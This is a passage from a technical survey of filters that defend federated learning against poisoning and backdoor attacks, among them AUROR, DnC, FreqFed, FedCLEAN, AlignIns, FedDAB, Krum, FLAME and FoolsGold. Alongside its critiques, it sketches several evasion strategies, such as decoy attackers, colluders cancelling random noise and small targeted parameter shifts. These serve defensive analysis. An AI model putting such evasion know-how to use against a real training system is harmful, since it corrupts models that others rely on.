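All the experiments used IID data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected AUROR to discard many honest clients with unusual data and pointed out that Shen and colleagues had not tested this. For example, an honest client that held only 8s would start with the same bias slopes as an attacker that labelled everything an 8.

Wrongly excluding a client also has little effect on accuracy when the data are IID. In the MNIST test with 30% malicious clients, Shen and colleagues compared the final model, trained on the remaining 21 clients' data, with one trained on data from 30 honest clients. Losing nine honest clients' worth of data lowered accuracy by only three points, because the other 21 had the same kinds of images and the model could still learn every digit. Accuracy could fall much further if the excluded clients were the only ones with a particular kind of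 data. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), repeats the three-point figure but lists AUROR as a defence for IID data only.

Khan and colleagues warn that MNIST can make a defence look better than it is, since attacks on such simple data may fail even without one. That is less of a concern here because attacks by nine malicious clients succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended model. They also warn against relying on simple attacks such as label flipping, as about 40% of the defence papers they surveyed did. This applies more directly to AUROR, which Shen and colleagues tested only against mislabelled data aimed at one class. Lyu and colleagues classify AUROR as a defence against untargeted but not targeted poisoning, although the experiments covered only the targeted kind. Zhang and colleagues later noted that even random or reversed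 updates do noticeable damage despite AUROR.

The thresholds are another reason for caution. Shen and colleagues knew which clients were malicious, and they do not say whether they set $\alpha$ before or after seeing how far apart the two groups were. If they set it afterwards, the perfect detection rates partly reflect a choice that a real server could not make. They report no results for other values of $\alpha$, so their tests do not show how much a poor choice matters.

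## Which features of an update reveal an attack?

Most filters reduce each client's update to a smaller set of features before comparing clients, because a whole update contains so many numbers that random differences between honest clients can hide an attack that changes only a few of those numbers. AUROR keeps only the parameters on which clients form two well-separated groups. Later filters examine the final layer, the signs of the parameters, the model's outputs or the direction of the update. The choice of features makes some attacks easier to detect and others harder.

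### Why it matters what the server compares

Suppose a model has 100,000 parameters, and honest clients' values for each one vary independently around a common average with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker's values vary the same way, except that the attacker shifts 64 of them by $5\sigma$.

A common way to compare two clients is the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between their values. Over $m$ parameters, the squared distance between two honest clients has a standard deviation of

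$$2\sigma^2\sqrt{2m}.$$

The attack adds $64 \times 25\sigma^2 = 1{,}600\sigma^2$ to the distance, provided that the server includes the 64 shifted parameters.

| Parameters compared | Standard deviation between honest clients | Added by the attack | Added, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $894\sigma^2$ | $1{,}600\sigma^2$ | 1.8 |
| Only the 64 shifted ones | $23\sigma^2$ | $1{,}600\sigma^2$ | about 70 |

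In the first case, about one honest pair in 27 would be that far apart by chance. Thirty honest clients form 435 pairs, so about 16 pairs would look as suspicious as a pair that includes the attacker. In the second case, the attack is obvious.

Real parameters are not independent, so the exact figures would differ. The server does not know which 64 parameters to check, and if it checks the wrong ones, the attack adds nothing to what it measures. Choosing features requires guessing what attackers will do, and an attacker who knows which features were chosen can try to evade the check.

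### The final layer

The final layer is a natural place to look for false labels. The bias of each class there responds to how many images carry its label. The weights also respond to what is in those images. With cross-entropy loss, the slope for the weights leading to class $c$ is the average over a client's images of

$$\big(p_c(x) - y_c(x)\big)\,h(x),$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $c$ for image $x$, $y_c(x)$ is 1 if the image carries the label $c$ and 0 if not, and $h(x)$ is the output of the previous layer.

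Once the model can recognise dogs, $p_{\text{dog}}$ is close to 1 for a picture of a dog. The difference is then close to 0 if the label is correct, so the picture hardly changes the weights, but close to 1 if a malicious client has relabelled the dog as a cat. The effect of a label flip on the update therefore tends to grow as the model improves. Swapping two labels, such as 3 and 5, leaves the bias slopes unchanged at the start of training, but the weights can still reveal the attack. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, the slope for the weights for the digit 5 shifts by $0.1(\bar{h}_5 - \bar{h}_3)$, where $\bar{h}_5$ and $\bar{h}_3$ are the average outputs of the previous layer for the two digits.

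In a method Tolpegin and colleagues published in 2020, the server collects each client's changes to the output parameters for a class that attackers might target, over many rounds. It rescales every parameter to the same variance and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The server then plots each update by its position along the first two directions.

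In the plots, malicious and honest updates formed separate groups, even when only 2% of the clients were malicious. But the data were IID, so label flipping was the main systematic difference between clients. With non-IID data, the first two directions might reflect honest differences in the mix of labels. The method also has no cut-off, so someone has to decide from the plot which updates are malicious. If the server does not know which class is under attack, it has to repeat the analysis for every class.

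*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes backdoors as harder to detect than label flips because the model works normally until the trigger appears in its input. A backdoor can also depend on earlier layers that learn to recognise the trigger.

### The direction in which updates vary most

A server that doesn't know where to look can search for a pattern that several malicious clients share. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed a filter of this kind called divide-and-conquer (DnC). The server picks a random subset of the parameters and subtracts the clients' average $\mu$ from each client's values $g_i$. It then finds the top singular vector $v$, the direction in which the remaining values vary most, and gives each client the score

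$$s_i = \big((g_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

It rejects the clients with the highest scores, repeats the process with new random subsets, and averages only the clients that pass every time.

Random subsampling saves computation but does not by itself make an attack more visible. In the example above, a random tenth of the parameters would contain about six of the 64 shifted ones, and the attack would add only 0.6 standard deviations to the squared distance. Detection therefore depends on the singular vector $v$. If $v$ pointed exactly along the attacker's shift, the shift would stand out by about 13 standard deviations. But the server has to estimate $v$ from the updates, so the method works best when several malicious clients push the model the same way. If honest clients fall into two groups with different data, $v$ may point from one group to the other instead.

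Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed stronger attacks, which reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier attacks did. They report that DnC was 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier robust methods. A practical drawback is that DnC bases the number of clients it rejects on an estimate of how many are malicious. If the estimate is above zero when there is no attack, it rejects honest clients.

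### The balance of signs

SignGuard, also from 2021, calculates what fractions of an update's values are positive, negative and zero, and clusters the clients by these three numbers. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) describe these fractions as a clustering input that treats all parameters alike.

The signs of an update's values can reveal an attack that can't be detected from the update's distance to the average. In the "a little is enough" (Lie) attack, malicious clients estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then all send the average minus a small multiple of the standard deviation, say $0.3\sigma$. Their squared distance from the average is then $0.09\sigma^2$ per parameter, compared with about $\sigma^2$ for an honest client, so they look more normal than the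 honest clients. But if the honest averages are close to zero, almost all of the malicious values are negative, compared with about half of an honest client's values.

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard on CIFAR-10 against ByzMean, an untargeted attack built on Lie. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy was 10% to 19% under plain averaging and 85% to 88% under SignGuard. Their own filter, AlignIns, came within 0.3 percentage points of SignGuard in each of these tests, and it also stopped backdoors in other tests.

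Counting the signs in an update is a poor way to detect small changes. In the example with 64 shifted parameters, the attack would change the number of positive values by about 32, while chance alone would vary it by about 158. Counting signs also can't detect that an update has been multiplied by 100, because the multiplication doesn't change any signs.

### Low frequencies

Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*, took a method from image compression. They treat a client's weights as a matrix and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves. Apart from a scaling constant, the strength of the wave with frequencies $k$ and $l$ is

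$$X(k,l) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,\cos\frac{k\pi(2m+1)}{2M}\,\cos\frac{l\pi(2n+1)}{2N},$$

where $x(m,n)$ is the weight in row $m$ and column $n$ of a matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns. For a square matrix, FreqFed keeps the waves for which $k + l$ is at most half the number of rows, which is about an eighth of them. It then compares clients by the angles between their remaining values and keeps the largest group.

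Fereidooni and colleagues argue that poisoning shifts energy among the low frequencies of a model's weights. They note that most of the weights' energy lies in these frequencies, and that neural networks learn the low frequencies of a function first. The second point is weaker support than it seems, because it concerns how a network's output varies with its input, not how its weights vary across a matrix. The order of the neurons in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, and reordering them changes the frequencies without changing what the network does. Comparing clients this way is still consistent, because they all start from the same shared model, but keeping the low frequencies may be little more than a fixed way of compressing the weights.

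Even so, FreqFed's reported results are strong. With 49% of clients malicious, an optimised untargeted attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.2% to 10.0%, and FreqFed restored it to 77.1%. With 30% malicious, FreqFed reduced the success rate of a pixel-pattern backdoor from 100% to 0%. It also worked when each client held only one class of images, but like AUROR, it needs most clients to be honest.

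### How the client's model behaves

The server can also run a client's model and examine its outputs. *DeepSight* (2022) combines this with a measure from the final layer. The server feeds random inputs to the client's model and to the shared model. For each class, it divides the client model's probability by the shared model's and averages the ratios over the inputs. These averages roughly indicate which classes the client trained on.

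The second feature is the update energy of each class,

$$e_c = |\Delta b_c| + \sum_j |\Delta w_{c,j}|,$$

where $\Delta b_c$ and $\Delta w_{c,j}$ are the client's changes to the bias and weights of class $c$ in the final layer. DeepSight squares the energies and divides each by their total, so that a client cannot hide the pattern by scaling its update up or down. Take an attacker whose images all carry the label 8, and count only the biases at the start of training. Their slopes are −0.9 for the 8 and 0.1 for each of the other nine digits, so the 8 accounts for $0.81 / 0.90 = 90\%$ of the squared energy.

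An honest client that holds only eights would produce the same 90%. DeepSight therefore groups clients that seem to have similar data and evaluates the groups, rather than rejecting a client on this figure alone. It can be seen as an automated successor to Tolpegin and colleagues' plots. *DeepSight* reports that the filter stopped leading backdoor attacks with a negligible effect on normal accuracy. The defence relies on clipping to limit any malicious updates that get through.

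Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025), in *FedCLEAN*, accept that DeepSight works against backdoors but object that it fails against untargeted attacks, where a single malicious update may be enough to ruin the model. Their own filter looks at activation maps, the outputs of a model's inner layers. Before training begins, the server trains a copy of the model on 250 trusted examples and records its activation maps. It uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. In each round, the server runs every client's model on the same 250 examples and calculates

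$$\varepsilon_i = \text{average of } (\hat{A}_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the client's activation map after the server subtracts a robust average of all clients' maps and rescales the result, and $\tilde{A}_i$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. An autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so a malicious model should have a large error.

FedCLEAN sorts clients by error and accepts them from the lowest up until the gap to the next error is wider than 30% of the whole range. Its predecessor, FedCAM, rejected every client above the average error, which excluded about 48% of honest clients when there was no attack. FedCLEAN reduced that share to less than 1% in tests on handwritten digits and clothing images with non-IID data. With 30% of clients malicious, it detected every attacker in four kinds of untargeted attack and excluded no honest clients.

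Perfect filtering did not always give the best accuracy. In one test on handwritten digits, where attackers added noise to their weights, neither FedCLEAN nor FedCAM made a filtering error, yet FedCLEAN reached 84.9% accuracy and FedCAM 92.1%. Ben Ghali and colleagues attribute such gaps to the random assignment of data to clients. If so, small differences between filters in their tables mean little.

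Attackers could also defeat the cut-off with a decoy, which none of the four tested attacks uses. Suppose honest errors lie between 0.01 and 0.02, all but one of the attackers have errors of 0.10, and the remaining attacker deliberately produces an error of 0.50. The range is 0.49, so a gap has to exceed 0.147 to stop the process, but the gap between the honest clients and most of the attackers is only 0.08. FedCLEAN would reject the decoy and accept all the other attackers.

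### AlignIns and direction alignment

The most recent filters here combine an overall check of an update's direction with a check of individual signs. Xu and colleagues designed AlignIns for backdoors, whose updates can be similar in size to honest ones. Its first check measures the angle between client $i$'s update $\Delta_i$ and the parameters $\theta$ of the current shared model:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \theta}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

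The score is 1 if the update points the same way as the model's parameter vector, −1 if it points the opposite way and 0 if the two are at right angles. Xu and colleagues assume that malicious clients' scores are similar to one another and differ from those of honest clients, because malicious clients train on the backdoor as well as the normal task.

The second check takes a vote among the clients on the sign of each parameter. For each client, AlignIns then selects the 30% of parameters with the largest values in that client's update and calculates the share $\rho_i$ whose signs match the majority:

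$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{\text{number of selected parameters with a different sign}}{\text{number of selected parameters}}.$$

If a client's three largest values have the signs +, − and −, and the majority signs are +, + and −, the score is two thirds. Leaving out small values helps because their signs are often close to random.

The cut-off for each check depends on how much the clients' scores vary in that round. AlignIns calculates

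$$\lambda_i = \frac{x_i - \text{median}(x)}{\text{standard deviation}(x)}$$

for both kinds of score $x$, and by default rejects a client if either result is above 1 or below −1. Unusually high agreement is therefore as suspicious as unusually low agreement. Finally, it clips the remaining updates to their median length.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious, plain averaging let backdoors succeed in 62% of cases on average when the data was IID. AlignIns reduced this to 2.2%, close to the 2.1% for an ideal filter that removed every attacker and no honest client. With non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$), AlignIns reduced the average from 54% to 1.8%, the same as the ideal filter.

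### What the cut-off does to honest clients

A limit of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores follow a bell curve and there is no attack, 32% of clients fall outside the limit on each check. If the two scores are independent, AlignIns rejects 53% of clients in total. An attack reduces false positives because it widens the spread of scores. With 16 honest clients and four attackers whose scores differ from the honest mean by five times the honest clients' standard deviation, the share of honest clients that fail one check drops from 32% to about 4%.

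Xu and colleagues report accuracy and attack success rates but not false positive rates. Without an attack, AlignIns lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On non-IID CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.2%. The larger drop would be consistent with the filter rejecting honest clients whose data includes classes that few other clients have.

The next table shows how often two backdoor attacks succeeded on non-IID CIFAR-10 with different cut-offs. BadNet trains on images with a fixed mark, and PGD also limits how far the malicious model moves from the shared one.

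| Cut-off for signs | Cut-off for direction | BadNet success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 63.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 57.5% | 81.3% |

The filter fails with loose cut-offs, as one would expect. More surprisingly, a stricter direction check let PGD succeed 64% of the time. Stricter filtering may have removed so many honest clients that the remaining attackers had more influence, or the results may vary a lot between runs. The 64% success rate does not fit Xu and colleagues' claim that stricter cut-offs reduce robustness only slightly. On CIFAR-100, all five settings kept the success rate below 1%, so the right cut-off depends on the data, and a real server cannot use attack success rates to choose it.

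AlignIns also depended on clipping more than its name suggests. In the BadNet test on non-IID CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 94% with only the sign check, 78% with only the direction check and 47% with both. It fell to 1.7% when Xu and colleagues added clipping. With IID data, either check alone kept it below 4%.

They also tested two attackers who knew the filter. One copied the signs of a random honest update, and the other matched the majority sign everywhere, which gave it a suspiciously perfect score. Both attacks succeeded in less than 2.5% of cases. A more careful attacker would aim for a typical score or use a decoy, as with FedCLEAN. Suppose 16 honest clients have direction scores near 0 and four attackers have scores of 0.1. The attackers are 2.5 standard deviations from the median, so AlignIns rejects them. If one attacker instead sends the shared model's parameters as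 its update, its score is 1 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.22. The other three are then only 0.46 standard deviations from the median and pass the direction check.

### FedDAB and the use of past signs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, built on AlignIns in a filter called FedDAB. It replaces the comparison with the shared model by the average similarity between a client's update and those of the other $n - 1$ clients:

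$$a_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}.$$

FedDAB keeps the sign check on the largest 30% of values but includes signs from the three previous rounds. It uses the same cut-off of one standard deviation from the median and the same clipping. It also adds a term to clients' training that pulls each client's internal representation of an image towards that of the shared model. Attackers can ignore this term, but it makes honest updates more alike, so malicious ones stand out more.

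On mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 ($\alpha = 1$), four kinds of backdoor succeeded in 3.2% of cases on average with FedDAB and 4.4% with AlignIns. Almost all of the difference comes from the tests in which 50% of clients were malicious, where the averages were 3.6% and 6.8%. With 30% malicious, they were 3.0% and 3.1%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took these figures from the round when the model's normal accuracy was highest, so the attacks may have worked better in other rounds.

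FedDAB limited the average success rate to about 14% even with 70% of clients malicious. This is surprising for a filter that treats the median as normal. The filter could work if malicious scores lay on both sides of the honest ones, leaving an honest client at the median, but an attacker could prevent this by giving all malicious clients similar scores.

Testing the components separately again shows that one feature is not enough for non-IID data. On CIFAR-100, the direction check alone kept attack success rates below 3% with $\alpha = 1$, but they rose to between 21% and 33% with $\alpha = 0.5$. The complete filter averaged 0.8% across both settings. Removing the past signs raised this average only to 1.1%, so they added little.

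FedDAB's formula for the sign history may also stop recorded signs from changing. For each parameter, FedDAB adds the sign of the client's new value to the three previously recorded signs and records the sign of the total. If a client's first two values are positive, FedDAB records a plus both times. A negative value in the third round gives $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$, so FedDAB records another plus, and from then on the three recorded pluses outweigh any new minus. A client could behave honestly for a few rounds and then attack without changing much of its recorded sign pattern. The direction check might still catch the attack, but the sign check would be far less useful.

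### Blind spots and costs

| Filter | What it examines | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues' PCA | Final-layer parameters of one class | Changes to other layers | Low, but the server repeats it for every class |
| DnC | Direction of greatest variation | Attackers that push in different directions | Repeated searches for a singular vector |
| SignGuard | Shares of positive, negative and zero values | Changes to few parameters | One count per update |
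| FreqFed | Low-frequency part of the weights | Changes at the frequencies it discards | Transforming every model and comparing all pairs |
| DeepSight | Outputs on random inputs, energy per class | Untargeted attacks | Running every client's model |
| FedCLEAN | Inner responses to trusted examples | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the examples | Training an autoencoder and running every client's model |
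| AlignIns | Angle to the shared model, agreement of large values' signs | Changes to few parameters | Sorting the values in every update |
| FedDAB | Similarity to other clients, signs over several rounds | Changes to few parameters, clients that turn malicious later | Storing past signs, extra training on clients |

The attack on 64 parameters would probably get past the two newest filters. AlignIns would examine the signs of 30,000 values, so 64 of them could change the score by at most about 0.2 percentage points. If signs varied like coin flips, chance alone would change it by 0.3 points. If the model's parameters were similar in size, the angle to the shared model would move by at most about one standard deviation, and that much only if every shift pointed the right way. Backdoors created by training on false data usually change far more parameters, so AlignIns can work well in tests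 and still miss this attack. AUROR would be more likely to find it because it checks each parameter separately.

It is also unclear whether AlignIns and FedDAB are better than all the older filters. They did better than Krum-style selection and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that are too similar, but neither team compared its filter with DnC, FreqFed, DeepSight or FedCLEAN.

Computing time is a minor obstacle for small systems. Xu and colleagues measured 0.13 seconds per round for AlignIns, compared with 4.02 seconds for a filter that combines three distance measures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for both AlignIns and FedDAB on different hardware. Memory is a bigger problem for FedDAB, whose sign history took 1.17 GB for 20 clients and 5.90 GB for 100. At that rate, a system with a million phones would need about 59 terabytes. Many phones would also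 not take part often enough to build a history.

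## How do filters form groups and decide which group to reject?

Most filters that compare clients with each other assume that honest clients are the majority, so they keep the main group and reject the rest. FoolsGold and CONTRA instead treat unusually similar clients as suspect. They assume that attackers resemble each other because they share a goal, while honest clients differ because their data differ. The two kinds of rule can reject entirely different clients from the same updates, and the updates alone may not show which choice is right.

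### One group or two?

In AUROR, k-means always returns two groups, and they can look convincing even if every client is honest. Suppose many honest clients' values for one parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. k-means splits the curve in the middle, which puts the two centres $1.6\sigma$ apart and makes the sum of squared distances to the nearest centre 64% lower than with a single centre.

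AUROR ignores such a split only if $\alpha$, the minimum separation it requires, is at least $1.6\sigma$.

A server can also test whether there is more than one group by comparing how much a second group reduces the variance within groups with the reduction expected if there were only one. Splitting a single bell curve in two already reduces the variance by about 64%, so a reduction of that size is no evidence of a second group, but a 95% reduction would be. The gap statistic makes this comparison using simulated data without groups. The silhouette score, another common way to choose the number of clusters, cannot test for a single group because it is undefined in that case. Even a good test cannot show that a group is malicious, because honest clients with different data can also form two groups.

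*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler and Samek, 2021) uses a different test. The method was designed for clients whose data are too different for one model. The server trains a shared model until the average update is close to zero. If individual clients still send large updates at that point, their updates conflict, and the server splits the clients into groups. If the individual updates are also small, all the clients stay in one group.

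Density clustering groups clients whose updates lie close together and marks isolated ones as outliers. It doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, so it can leave all clients in a single group.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out that a fixed number of groups also helps attackers. Suppose that seven honest clients send 1 for some parameter, two attackers send −1 and a third attacker sends −50 as a decoy. With two groups, k-means puts the decoy in one and everyone else in the other. The server then rejects the decoy and accepts the other two attackers' updates. Planting several different backdoors at once can have a similar effect, because two groups cannot separate three kinds of client.

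### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum avoids explicit clusters. It gives each client a score based on its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discards the others. It has to supply $f$, the number of attackers to guard against.

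Blanchard and colleagues leave distant updates out of the score because, if it covered all of them, the update nearest the overall average would win. One attacker could then send an extreme value to shift the average, and a second could send exactly the shifted average and be chosen.

For example, suppose six clients each send an update of length 1 for a model with only two parameters, so the updates are arrows that can differ only in direction. The squared distance between two updates is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. With $f = 1$, each client's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three nearest clients.

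| Client | Direction | Most similar client | Cosine similarity to it | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | B | 0.82 | 3.06 |
| B | 35° | A and C | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| C | 70° | D | 0.999 | 0.72 |
| D | 72° | C | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| E | 105° | D | 0.84 | 2.00 |
| F | 200° | E | −0.09 | 8.69 |

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates. AlignIns also uses it to compare an update with the shared model. Krum selects C, which is in the middle of the group and nearly identical to D.

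Using a single client's update wastes the work of the others, so Multi-Krum averages the updates of the $m$ best clients. In the example, it leaves out only client F when $m = 5$. Blanchard and colleagues' original version picks one client, removes it from the list and repeats the selection on the rest, which requires $n - m > 2f + 2$. With ten clients and $f = 2$, this allows only three picks. They also suggested calculating the scores once and taking the $m$ clients with the lowest scores, but left open whether this was safe.

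In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved that, for this simpler version, the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average is at most a multiple of the honest clients' variance. With ten clients and $f = 2$, the multiple is at most about 4.4 if Multi-Krum keeps eight clients and about 7.8 for Krum. They call this the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already given a bound for a nearly identical rule, using a different definition of robustness. The 2022 rule counts one more neighbour in each score, so it can tolerate four attackers among ten clients instead of three.

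The choice of group can be arbitrary, as one of Bareilles and colleagues' worst cases shows. Two of ten clients send −1, six send 0 and two send 0.99. Multi-Krum with $f = 2$ rejects the pair at −1 because the pair at 0.99 is slightly closer to the centre. If the pair at −1 is honest and the pair at 0.99 is malicious, the honest average is −0.25, but the server gets about +0.25. To get the honest pair rejected, the attackers only had to send values slightly closer to the centre.

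### FLAME

FLAME uses density clustering and then limits the damage from attackers that the clustering misses. In each round, the server follows these steps:

1. It calculates the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a density clustering method, with a minimum group size of $n/2 + 1$. Since only one group can be that large, every client outside it counts as an outlier, and the server rejects it.
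3. It calculates the median length $S$ of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones, and clips the accepted updates to that length.
4. It averages the clipped updates and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every parameter of the new shared model. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images and text and to 0.01 for network traffic.

HDBSCAN links the closest pair of clients first, then the next closest, and so on, so that groups grow and merge. With FLAME's settings, it considers every group formed during this process that contains more than half of the clients and picks the one with the most even density. In principle, FLAME can therefore handle several groups of attackers, because each is too small to qualify. Nguyen and colleagues report that no backdoor worked in a test where 40 of 100 clients were malicious and were split into as many as eight groups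 with different backdoors. Their figures imply that FLAME rejected all 40 attackers and only two honest clients.

They also write that an attacker cannot change the cosine distance by scaling up its update. This is true when the distance is measured between updates, but the algorithm they print compares the clients' whole models. A model is the old shared model plus the update, so scaling the update changes the model's direction. That should make a scaled-up attack easier to spot, but it also makes small differences between updates harder to see when the shared model is large.

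Clustering, clipping and noise depend on each other. In a test on traffic from internet-connected household devices, with 40% of clients malicious, noise alone stopped the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, and accuracy fell to 54%. After clustering, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80%. Adding clipping brought accuracy back to 100%.

The clustering step can also fail completely. Nguyen and colleagues gave 80 of 200 clients random shares of poisoned data, from 5% to 20%, to fill the gap between honest and malicious models. Every client that the clustering rejected was honest, and about two thirds of those it accepted were malicious. The backdoor worked 100% of the time, but it never worked with clipping and noise.

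The evidence for adding noise comes from experiments like this one. Nguyen and colleagues also give a proof based on differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a change in the data can affect the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 3,705 for images, which is so large that the limit rules out practically nothing.

FLAME also rejects many honest clients. On Reddit posts, every client it accepted was honest, but so were 78% of the clients it rejected. Nguyen and colleagues report this as a "true positive rate" of 22%, which they define as the share of rejected clients that were malicious.

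### CosDefense

Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) proposed CosDefense in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*. The server calculates the absolute cosine similarity between each client's update and the shared model, using only the last layer's weights. It rescales the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Then it keeps the clients that score below the average and rejects the rest, regardless of which group is larger.

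The rule depends on attackers scoring high. Yaldiz and colleagues found that average similarity rose sharply under an attack that sends a negative multiple of the honest updates. Suppose seven of ten clients are attackers with scores around 0.95 and the other three are honest with scores around 0.1. The average is about 0.7, so the rule keeps the three honest clients, whereas a majority rule would keep the attackers. But an attacker that can produce a low score passes, however unusual its update is in other ways.

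CosDefense's cut-off is much stricter than its description, in which the server labels a client malicious if its score is much higher than the others. In the algorithm, the score only has to reach the average. The highest score is always 1, so unless all scores are equal, CosDefense rejects at least one client in every round, even without an attack. If honest scores are spread evenly, it rejects half of the clients.

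In the main test of CosDefense, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each of 1,000 rounds, and 30 of the 100 turned malicious at round 200. Final accuracy on handwritten digits was 83% with CosDefense, 19% with a clipped median and 10% with Krum, which is no better than guessing. Random selection may explain part of Krum's failure. Krum can tolerate at most three attackers among ten clients, but once 30 clients are malicious, the server picks four or more of them in 35% of rounds.

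### When similarity is the suspicious sign

FoolsGold targets sybils, fake clients controlled by one person. Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). Sybils that pursue the same goal send similar updates round after round, while updates from honest clients with different data should be less alike. FoolsGold relies on this difference, so it needs no estimate of the number of attackers, and its designers report that it works even when sybils outnumber honest clients.

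The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of totals. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, this comparison concentrates on the output-layer parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. Each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i$, then determines its weight:

1. FoolsGold multiplies the similarity between clients $i$ and $j$ by $v_i / v_j$ if $v_j$ is larger. This "pardoning" step protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil, because the sybil resembles another sybil even more.
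2. It subtracts the client's highest remaining similarity from 1, and rescales the results so that the largest is 1.
3. It replaces each result $a$ with $\ln\frac{a}{1-a} + 0.5$, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The last step turns gradual differences into a nearly yes-or-no decision. A client with $a$ below about 0.38 gets zero weight, and one above about 0.62 gets full weight. FoolsGold is formally a weighting method, but giving a client zero weight has the same effect as excluding it.

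CONTRA, by Awan, Luo and Li, builds on this idea. It measures a client's alignment as the average of its $k$ highest similarities, so a single chance resemblance matters less. It lowers the influence of highly aligned clients in the current round and reduces their reputation, which makes the server less likely to select them again. In label-flipping tests, CONTRA had an average attack success rate of 0.9% and an average accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 3.2% and 76.3% for FoolsGold.

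Both methods rely on at least two attackers sending similar updates. In one of Awan and colleagues' tests, reducing the number of attackers from 20 to one raised CONTRA's attack success rate from 1.9% to 8.4%. They suggest adding Multi-Krum to catch isolated attackers, and doing so lowered the rate to 2.7%. Two colluding attackers can also disguise their updates if one adds a random vector $\varphi$ and the other subtracts it. The updates are then no longer similar, but $\varphi$ cancels in the sum, so the damage is the same.

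The methods also depend on differences between honest clients. Tian, Zhang and colleagues note in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks* that FoolsGold adapts poorly when honest clients have similar data. In Awan and colleagues' test with ten honest and five malicious clients, the attack success rate against FoolsGold was 0% when each client held a single digit and 6.7% when every client had the same mix. Majority rules, by contrast, work best when honest clients are alike.

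*FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) also looks for colluders by their similarity. It treats clients as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar clients, and cuts the network where the links are weakest. It also uses colluders' tendency to stay similar over time.

### Two verdicts on the same six updates

The rules can disagree about which of the six updates in the table above to reject. Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ rejects only F. A density rule that links clients up to 40° apart also rejects only F, because A to E form a chain and F is 95° from the nearest of them.

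A rule that rejects clients with a similarity above 0.9 would instead reject C and D, one of which Krum ranked best. If the table shows the accumulated updates, step 2 of FoolsGold gives weights of 0.18 to A and B, almost 0 to C and D, 0.30 to E and 1 to F. Step 3 then reduces every weight except F's to zero, so F, the only client that the majority rule rejected, determines the whole result.

Two situations could produce these updates. C and D could be sybils that hide in the middle of the honest clients, and F could be a hospital with unusual patients, or C and D could be two honest hospitals that serve the same town, and F could be a lone attacker. The server would need other evidence to tell the cases apart, such as a trusted set of examples.

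### The largest group

Sattler and colleagues also used their clustering method to detect malicious clients. They treat the largest cluster as honest and exclude the others. Unlike FLAME's rule, theirs does not require the largest cluster to contain more than half of the clients.

Suppose that 40 of 100 clients are honest and the attackers form two groups of 30. If the clustering separates all three groups, the largest-cluster rule keeps the honest one. FLAME cannot accept that group on its own, because it requires a group of at least 51 members. Now suppose that 60 clients are honest but split into two groups of 30 because their data differ, while the 40 attackers act together. The largest-cluster rule then keeps the attackers and rejects every honest client. FLAME would have to combine at least two of the groups, so it would keep some honest clients, but it may keep the attackers too.

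### No attackers, several groups or a bad round

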